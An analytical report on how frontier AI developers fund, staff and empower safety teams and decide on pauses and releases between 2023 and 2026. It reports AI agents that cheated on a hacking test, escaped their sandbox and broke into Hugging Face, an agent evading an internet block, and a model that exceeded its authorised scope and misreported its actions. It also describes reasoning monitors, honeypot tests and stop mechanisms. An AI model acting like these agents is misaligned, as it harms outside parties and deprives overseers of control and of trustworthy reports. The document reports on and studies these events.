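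The incident is a better argument for having both kinds of expert look at the same test. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on employees' coding, so it paid less attention to research tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate deserves some caution, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for. Still, the agents had discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, and someone looking for misalignment would probably have recognized it sooner than someone measuring how well the agents could hack.

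Other hacking tests have gone wrong in a similar way. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had exceeded the intended boundaries of tests run by two outside partners, and Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own a few days earlier. After several cases in one summer, testers can no longer leave a model's own misbehaviour for others to study.

Teams can work together without merging. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's public models for both jailbreaks and scheming, each using its own tests. The exercise ran different tests side by side on finished products, which is much easier than running a hacking test on an unreleased prototype. Google DeepMind's risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro may be a better example for routine use, because it combined the work of ASAT and its partner teams while the specialists stayed separate.

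Separate teams have another advantage. People who design a hacking test have some reason to treat a model's escape as a fault in their sandbox, fix it and carry on, which is roughly what happened in early July. A misalignment team with no stake in finishing the test would be more likely to ask why the model tried to get out.

Separate teams therefore seem better for designing tests, as long as alignment researchers review the riskiest capability tests in advance and read the models' reasoning while the tests run. OpenAI has taken a step towards this by sending alerts from its reasoning monitors to both security and research staff. The gap in outside scrutiny is larger, because the tasks announced for the four assessors don't include checking how OpenAI contains its hacking tests.

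## How compute and staff were allotted to safety teams

Red teams and alignment researchers need staff and compute for their experiments. Both are easier to measure than a team's influence, but frontier developers publish few figures for either. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its compute was unusually specific, though people still disagree about what the company promised.

### The wording of the 20 percent pledge

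When OpenAI launched Superalignment on 5 July 2023, it pledged that over four years it would put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" into working out how to align superintelligence. In a shorter version at the top of the announcement, OpenAI mentioned the new team and then dedicated the compute "to this effort". By October, it wrote more cautiously that it "plan[ned]" to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by June 2023.

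Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, was impressed by OpenAI's investment in alignment. In posts quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), he called it the largest ever made and said it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research until then.

The words "to date" limited the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, so it didn't cover chips the company bought later. OpenAI also didn't explain how it would spread the compute over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, cites a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little until the fourth.

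### What the pledged compute would be worth later

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its total tripled every year after that. The growth rate is not a reported figure and was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. At the start, 20 percent of the company's compute would be 20 units and 5 percent would be 5.

| Date | Total compute | 20 units as a share of the total | 5 units as a share of the total |
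|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

After three years, even 20 units would be less than 1 percent of OpenAI's compute. On the generous reading, the company owed 20 units in each of four years, or 80 in all. It could have provided nothing for the first three years and then supplied all 80 units in the fourth, using about 3 percent of its compute.

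Spending most of the compute late could be justified because running many copies of Superalignment's planned automated alignment researcher would need far more compute than building it. But the team still needed enough compute for the experiments required to build it, and had set itself a four-year deadline.

The four years end in July 2027. Strictly speaking, OpenAI could therefore still keep the pledge, although it disbanded the team in May 2024.

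### What the team received

About six people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came from a regular budget that OpenAI reviewed each quarter. Between reviews, the team could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but senior managers routinely refused. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

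Despite the shortage, the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. According to one source, the shortage mainly held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

All of Kahn's sources were anonymous and feared losing their jobs or equity. OpenAI was then threatening, in its exit agreements, to take back equity from former employees who criticized the company. Kahn's article cites no internal budget. People close to the team would have known what it requested and received, but they may have known less about the resources other teams were using for related work.

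After resigning in May 2024, Leike supported part of the account under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He gave no figures, so his posts are good evidence of a shortage but don't show how large it was.

The sources also disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned as chief executive. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

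A later figure is more precise but harder to check. Daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* briefly summarizes a New Yorker investigation, which it reports found that Superalignment received only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. It is unclear from the summary which total this is a percentage of. If it was OpenAI's total in May 2024, then at the assumed growth rate, 20 units would be about 8 percent of it and 5 units about 2 percent. The team would then have received far less than the generous reading required, but might have received close to what the most modest one did.

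### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and agreeing that OpenAI had to strengthen its safety work as the stakes of its models rose. They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work for later ones.

A group of senators then asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate the 20 percent it had pledged or, if it wasn't going to, what percentage would go to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). In a reply dated 31 July 2024, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Bloomberg's report doesn't include a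 figure for what the company had spent so far.

The next day, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access* (2024), Altman described the commitment as "at least 20%" of computing resources for safety efforts across the company. OpenAI is right that the pledge was never for one team alone, since it said in its original announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute", but those teams were supposed to contribute to superintelligence alignment. "Safety" is a much broader category that could include filters for ChatGPT or fraud investigations, so OpenAI could meet the target without giving any more compute to the problem it had named in 2023.

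### Competition for compute in 2026

Researchers outside the safety teams also had requests for compute refused. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, February 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers applied to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on large language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed the wider claim that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research, and said such research still received most of the company's compute.

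That was nearly two years after Superalignment closed, and the executives may have been using different rules by then. Still, the evidence makes it plausible that the team lost out partly because it was one of many groups whose work did little for the main product. This would be an ordinary reason for a shortage, but the company had publicly promised alignment special treatment.

OpenAI's compute for safety was in the news again in August 2026 because of a different 20 percent figure, the overhead of its new monitoring. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the figure applies only to the work that the system covers. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explained that this does not mean OpenAI devotes 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. If the monitored work used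 30 of every 100 units of compute, for example, monitoring would add 6. This extra compute is needed for as long as the monitoring runs, and none of it necessarily goes to research.

### Headcounts

Most public staffing numbers come from press reports, passing remarks or recruitment posts. The table includes figures from earlier sections so that readers can compare the definitions.

| Company and date | People | Who is in the count | Origin of the figure |
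|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 100 | People doing practical alignment work, across many teams | Leike's estimate |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | About 25 | Superalignment when it closed | Press report |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | About 16, down from about 30 | Staff working on AGI safety | Estimate by a former employee |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 30 to 50 | AGI alignment and frontier safety | The team itself |
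| Anthropic, December 2025 | 15 | Researchers on the Frontier Red Team | Press report |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | About 30 | Anthropic Institute, including the red team | Press report |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | About 150 | Product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy | Company post |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | About 200 | People who "work on safety" | Court testimony |
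| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | About 90 | Responsibility staff due to move to global affairs | Press report |

Google DeepMind's safety researchers said that any count of their group from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary, and that this excluded people working on present-day safety. They reported that the group grew 39 percent in 2023 and 37 percent in the first part of 2024. At those rates, it had nearly doubled since the start of 2023, when it numbered perhaps between 16 and 26 people. The researchers calculated growth using one arbitrary boundary, but expected others to give similar results.

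The figures for the 2024 decline in OpenAI's safety staff come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left that April. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that people had been "individually giving up". In the statement Goldman quoted, a company spokesperson defended OpenAI's safety record but did not address his figures. Kokotajlo also said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, so closing a team didn't necessarily reduce the number of safety staff.

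OpenAI's figure of 200 comes from Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined its board in August 2024. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company around the same time as Altman, who took the stand on 12 May 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The Verge's live blog of the trial, by Lopatto and Field (2026), has a short entry on his testimony, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. He listed these groups:

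- Safety Systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- Preparedness, which deals with the Preparedness Framework
- Alignment, which helps train models to "align with human values"
- Model Policy, which develops the Model Spec
- other teams that focus on investigations

Kolter said other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and to AGI Readiness, another closed team, but "some" could mean most of it or very little. The entry doesn't give a headcount for each group, so it doesn't show how many of the 200 work on the risks that Superalignment studied.

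Anthropic's count of 150 engineers reflects a temporary surge during its April effort to strengthen its defences. The company also moved researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and it paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. There seems to be no public total for Anthropic's permanent safety staff.

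### Why the counts cannot be ranked

OpenAI's count of 200 safety staff is not directly comparable with Google DeepMind's 30 to 50. OpenAI's count includes people who build guardrails and investigate abuse, while Google DeepMind's excludes Gemini Safety and the responsibility teams. The figures are also almost two years apart.

Kokotajlo's estimate is more comparable to Google DeepMind's, since both concern AGI safety in 2024. But Google DeepMind counted people who test models for dangerous abilities, and it is unclear whether Kokotajlo counted the people who do this work in Preparedness. That choice alone could account for a difference of ten people.

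Some of the counts also overlap, so adding the rows for one company would count some people more than once. Many of Superalignment's 25 members were presumably among Kokotajlo's original 30, and the Anthropic Institute's total includes the red team.

The headcounts are also a poor measure of how much a team could do. Superalignment's 25 researchers could not run experiments for which they had no chips, and no developer has published compute figures for its safety teams to compare with the headcounts.

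### Whether naming a category protected its resources

If Kahn's sources are right, naming superintelligence alignment as a priority did not protect its compute at OpenAI. But because OpenAI had publicly pledged a specific amount, outsiders could see the shortage. Without that number, Leike's complaint would have sounded like any manager's complaint about a budget, and the senators would have had no promise to ask about. OpenAI made no such pledge to Safety Systems or Preparedness, so outsiders cannot judge in the same way whether those teams were short. Superalignment might have received even less without the pledge, but no public evidence shows whether it would have.

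The sources attributed the compute shortage to the loss of Sutskever's support. They said he was the only member of the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute, and he stopped working at OpenAI after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. If so, the team's resources depended more on one executive's standing than on its risk category. But one source claimed the shortage began before that November, which would mean that even his support wasn't enough.

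Anthropic has tried to use public goals to direct resources. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap calls them a "forcing function" for getting departments to coordinate, and Anthropic believes its Responsible Scaling Policy had this effect on its ASL-3 protections. But in May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its long-term security research by four and a half months to use the same resources for broader security improvements. In October it retired its alignment goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals would work better. It had found that one of the promised checks on training data caught nothing that its existing reviews missed.

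With the delay, Anthropic moved resources from one security goal to another, and a company can drop a goal without reassigning anyone, so neither change shows that Anthropic cut its safety staff. Because Anthropic had published the goals, it had to explain the changes, so outsiders learned more about them than they do about most internal budgets.

Anthropic's largest known transfer of staff didn't depend on a tracked risk category. Its security team started the April effort because a new model had become a target for well-resourced attackers and employees were using many more autonomous agents. The company prioritized the work over research where necessary, and teams had to meet exit criteria before they could leave.

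OpenAI requires monitoring for reinforcement learning and for evaluations with tools once a model is about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the compute for monitoring should grow along with that work. Its Superalignment team, by contrast, had to ask for compute every quarter, and executives could refuse without stopping any product.

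## Who can delay or stop a model

A safety team with enough staff and compute to find a danger still depends on someone to act on it. Suppose a biologist at an AI company finds that a new model gives dangerously good laboratory advice. She can report the result, a review group can recommend a delay, an executive can decide whether to delay, and a board can overrule the executive. If the biologist can only report the result, the release depends on people who didn't run the tests and who usually have other goals too.

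### Who holds each power

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules, in an appendix to the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, while the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. A member who objects to a launch therefore depends on that leadership for reappointment. The group must also aim for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which probably favours adding a safeguard over delaying a launch.

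OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision. SiliconANGLE reported in December 2023 that the original plan included this power. OpenAI set up the board's Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations, and one of its first jobs was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as having the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

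That authority helps only if the directors hear about a disagreement. The committee can demand reports from the leadership, but the framework describes no direct route from the testers to the committee. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a tester can usually find out whether the group accepted her finding, unless the information is highly sensitive. Employees can also report suspected violations under a separate policy.

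In its governance framework, OpenAI also gives the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. It refers readers to the same appendix for details of release decisions, so it is unclear whether the Irish directors could hold back a model in Europe on their own.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to release a model. The board could presumably overrule them, as company boards usually can. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has only indirect influence, through outside reviews and its say in who sits on the board.

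Google is the least specific of the three. Its Frontier Safety Framework doesn't name the body that decides on a release, and neither of Google DeepMind's two councils has a published veto. Shane Legg's AGI Safety Council may well have more influence in practice, since he co-founded DeepMind.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The team that ran the tests | "Internal subject matter experts" | No team named |
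| Recommend | Safety Advisory Group | Employees who look for weaknesses in the draft Risk Report | Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council |
| Decide | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No named body; a "governance function" for low-risk releases |
| Overrule | Board, advised by its Safety and Security Committee | Board, presumably; the Trust indirectly | No body named |
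| Governing text | Preparedness Framework, Appendix B (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026); Responsibility & Safety web page |

### How OpenAI decided on Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing a few days of internal tests and expert judgment. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI had already said it would release Astra eventually.

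In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many tasks involving Astra. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, so those researchers could resume sooner than others.

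Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, told reporters that the holds would last "as long as it takes" for training runs to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Her comments show that she supported the holds, but not that she ordered them.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Its main evidence for the safeguards came from two sets of tests. In cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In honeypot tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never targeted the surrounding security systems, while Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 56 percent of the time.

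The release followed on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber features. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue, so this restriction had a commercial cost. Whoever made the decision therefore had business reasons to release the model and to open up the features that made it dangerous.

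| Date in 2026 | Step | Responsible under the framework | Named in OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 August | Could not rule out Critical; paused some work on Astra | Safety Advisory Group assesses; chief executive or designee decides | No one |
| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks; kept the largest run on hold | Chief executive or designee, where the framework applied | No one |
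| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | Chief executive or designee, where the framework applied | No one |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical; judged its safeguards sufficient | Safety Advisory Group recommends; chief executive or designee decides | No one |

OpenAI used "we" in describing every step. The Safety Advisory Group presumably reviewed the evidence, since the rules require it, but these posts don't mention the group. They therefore don't show whether it agreed with the release, wanted a longer delay or would have accepted a shorter one.

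The order of events also limited the effect of OpenAI's strictest rule, which halts development of a Critical model until the company has specified suitable safeguards. Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical and continued some training under tighter controls. By the time it formally rated Astra, it considered the safeguards good enough, so the rule never forced a complete halt. To its credit, OpenAI began adding protections before it was sure it had to, as its framework prescribes for models that seem likely to cross a threshold.

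The people who write the thresholds also have some power over a release. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI defined Critical partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only for many well-protected critical systems. Astra might not have met the older definition, at least on this criterion. But under the 2023 rules, OpenAI couldn't have further developed a model that remained Critical after safeguards.

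### Stopping a run that is already under way

A release decision can take weeks, but an AI agent that is breaking into another company's computers has to be stopped within minutes. Since August, OpenAI has given staff who respond to alerts some of the authority to stop a model. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This duty is clearer than the one OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have had in June, when they advised that a suspicious test didn't have to stop.

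An incident tested the new system on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If this was a top-priority alert, the staff missed the 30-minute target by a wide margin. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, by its own later account.

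The company has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can cut off further output from a research model within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. This solves the technical part of the problem, but most of the delay in September may have come from people deciding what to do. A faster switch won't reduce that delay unless someone on duty is willing to use it.

### A model shelved for its behaviour

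In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the head of Safety Systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and telling users what it had done. In tests, it sometimes continued a task without asking permission or gave a false account of its actions.

The model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

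Poor honesty and a tendency to exceed instructions are not tracked categories. The Safety Advisory Group could have considered them under cybersecurity, because a model with Critical cyber abilities needs protections against its own unauthorized actions. But Jain cited the model's behaviour, not a threshold, as the reason for the decision. OpenAI seems to have kept the promise it made after the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

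NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers had flagged the behaviour during testing, so their findings must have reached someone who could cancel a release. These accounts don't identify that person, and Jain may have made the decision, recommended it or only explained it. In November, OpenAI wrote that safety reviews between stages may go to the Safety Advisory Group, with a board committee overseeing the process. That wording doesn't make clear whether a case like this one has to go to the group.

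OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an older example of a launch date apparently taking priority over testing. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had compressed the Preparedness team's testing into about a week to meet its launch schedule. A company spokesperson denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Preparedness had a mandate, a list of tracked categories and the power to report, but the schedule limited what the team could learn before reporting. OpenAI has since changed its framework, and many of the people involved have changed too, so the episode is weak evidence about its decisions in 2026.

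### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

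Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace. This is a reasonable argument about competition, but the change removes the commitment in a close race, when outsiders most need a promise made in advance. A company then has more to lose by pausing than when it is comfortably ahead. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

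Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a narrower exception, which lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Both companies' exceptions let them loosen their own rules in response to a less careful rival, though OpenAI's applies to the strength of its safeguards and Anthropic's to whether it stops.

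The change probably weakened Anthropic's safety teams in internal arguments. Before, if a team showed that the safeguards were inadequate, it could cite a published rule that required a pause. Now it may also have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that pausing is worth losing ground to competitors.

The publication Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, but that title proved too strong. Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month that April, and OpenAI paused several kinds of training over the summer. In September, Anthropic's leadership urged all AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman backed the idea. The proposal fits Anthropic's argument because a shared slowdown wouldn't give the lead to the least careful developer.

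### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment and had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express (2026) reproduces statements from both sides.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that he was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation, so "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that employees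 who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next".

OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company has never dismissed anyone for that. They also agreed with the researchers that the industry needs to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring.

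OpenAI did not disclose the alleged violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to share information with an outside investigator can break a confidentiality rule while doing it, especially if the limits are vague. In a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the three researchers asked for "well-defined internal procedures" for such work.

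The dispute matters for the power to report, because outside investigators can bring a finding to people it might not reach through managers. METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident established much of what the public knows about the agents' motives, and the investigators relied partly on people inside OpenAI for the evidence. If employees now think they could be fired for such contact, they may share less, even if OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals is true.

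Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. In November, OpenAI still named METR as one of four assessors, but gave it a narrower task than METR had proposed. It is harder to check whether OpenAI's staff have become more cautious, because there would be little evidence of staff keeping quiet.

### David Robinson's argument about culture

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He blames the company's culture, which he thinks new regulations alone would not fix. He also expects AI companies'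 practice of solving problems as they appear to fail once AI agents can act on their own. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson wants frontier developers to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. A few days earlier, OpenAI had called safety cases an "aspirational north star" but said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new generation of models behaves in unexpected ways (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Robinson partly agrees, since he also calls for a new science of controlling autonomous AI systems.

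The reported testing of GPT-4o supports his argument, because OpenAI already had a framework and a testing team, but the testers lacked time. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against his argument, or at least evidence that the culture was changing, because the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

Culture and rules are also harder to separate than Robinson's argument suggests. Nuclear plants and airports are careful partly because their rules let staff stop work without first having to argue for a delay. At OpenAI, a hurried culture could leave testers too little time to be sure of a finding before it reached the Safety Advisory Group. The company could then still set aside the group's advice to meet a launch date without anyone outside knowing. OpenAI already keeps an internal record of the group's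 decisions and reasoning. Publishing the group's recommendation with each major release would reveal such cases, and the company could do that without waiting for its culture to change.

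## New risk categories and the teams created for them, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers have taken on many new safety subjects since 2023, but they haven't added all of them to their official lists of risk categories. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of dishonesty and unauthorized actions, neither of which was a tracked category. When developers did add a subject to their lists, they didn't always add staff to work on it.

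### AI self-improvement at OpenAI

AI self-improvement means using AI systems to speed up AI research, including research on their own successors. If it becomes recursive, each generation of models does much of the work of building the next.

OpenAI included AI research in its model autonomy category in December 2023 and made self-improvement a separate tracked category on 15 April 2025. It argued that a rapid acceleration in AI research would be hard to track and could have severe effects that are hard to predict. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months, with an advance like the one from the o1 model to o3 taking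 about four weeks.

OpenAI did not create a new team for the category. Its Preparedness team was already testing models for autonomy. The first models released under the new rules were o3 and o4-mini. The Safety Advisory Group found that both were below High in all three tracked categories, according to their system card.

In December 2025, OpenAI was looking for a new head of Preparedness. It had moved Aleksander Madry to other work the year before. Sam Altman's post about the job, quoted by Fortune (2025), mentioned cybersecurity, biology and "the safety of running systems that can self-improve". These subjects closely match OpenAI's three tracked categories, which probably influenced how it defined the job.

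OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. He announced the move on 3 February 2026. He had spent about nine months at Anthropic after working on synthetic data for Gemini at Google DeepMind, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026).

Shivam reports in *AI firms brace for self-improving autonomous systems* that by May, OpenAI was offering up to $445,000 for a researcher in Preparedness to study the risks of recursive self-improvement. TNW reported in August that Scandinaro had given up leading Preparedness after about five months and was now working on recursive self-improvement. In its statement, OpenAI denied disbanding the team but didn't dispute his move. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical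 capabilities, and for self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain. OpenAI didn't name these leaders, though Scandinaro would be an obvious choice for self-improvement.

Self-improvement is a broad subject at OpenAI, although his new brief leaves out biology and most of cybersecurity, and TNW described it as narrower than the old one. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, covers "any mitigation for loss of control risk" and lists seven areas of work. Only one of them, tracking how far AI can replace the company's technical staff, directly measures the tracked category. The others include monitoring models that are more capable than people, automating the search for severe misbehaviour, and developing ways to verify that companies comply with future safety agreements.

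Some of the advertised work closely resembles Superalignment's plans for AI-assisted oversight and automated checking, but the advertisement doesn't show that the same people stayed or that the same projects continued.

Self-improvement has since become less speculative. OpenAI said that by September 2026 its AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). That sounds close to the High threshold, although three days of an agent's work may be worth much less than three days of a good engineer's, especially if someone has to check it.

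Anthropic added automated AI research to its policy in October 2024, six months before OpenAI gave the subject its own category. Anthropic has not announced a separate team for it. In the papers for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. A few days later, METR estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

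That blog post was written by an employee of OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. He reports that skeptics objected to Anthropic's heavy redactions in METR's public report, and that some attributed much of the progress to spending on compute. If they are right about compute, a threshold for progress caused by AI will be hard to apply, because someone has to separate the models' contribution from that of the new chips.

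### Misalignment and manipulation at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind added misalignment to the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. Shah and Farquhar, describing their own team's work, write that this made it the first company to include a section on the subject. OpenAI's framework had covered autonomy since 2023, and Anthropic's had covered autonomous replication. The claim therefore depends on treating misalignment as distinct from both autonomy and automated AI research, as Shah and Farquhar do, though they concede that the subjects overlap.

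At Google DeepMind, ASAT and its predecessors had worked on misalignment for years before the subject entered the framework. The framework gave the team a more regular duty, and ASAT's tests of stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) became part of the risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro.

Google DeepMind may now have a separate team for some of this work. Shallow Review lists a Loss of Control team, which covers alignment tests and control (limiting the damage that an untrustworthy model could do), and another team for threat scenarios, tests for dangerous abilities, and the framework. The list is undated, so it is unclear how soon after the framework changed Google DeepMind set up the Loss of Control team.

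Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the third version of its framework in September 2025. Shah and Farquhar credit the tests to a partner team, which they don't name. People at Google DeepMind had already studied manipulation in 2024 as part of their research on the ethics of AI assistants, though developing a publishable method for testing it is more demanding. The Gemini Safety team that builds protections against misuse also lists manipulation as part of its work. The category therefore seems to have given new work to existing teams.

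Regulation may have influenced when Google added harmful manipulation. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, with harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks, and Google added the category two months later. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, because Google already studied the subject and could have been planning the change anyway. The legal influence is much clearer at OpenAI and xAI. Both added harmful manipulation in documents that explicitly respond to European rules, though neither company named a team for it.

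### Emotional reliance and the welfare of models

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025. Some of its researchers were already studying such reliance when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update that April, but their findings had no formal role in the launch.

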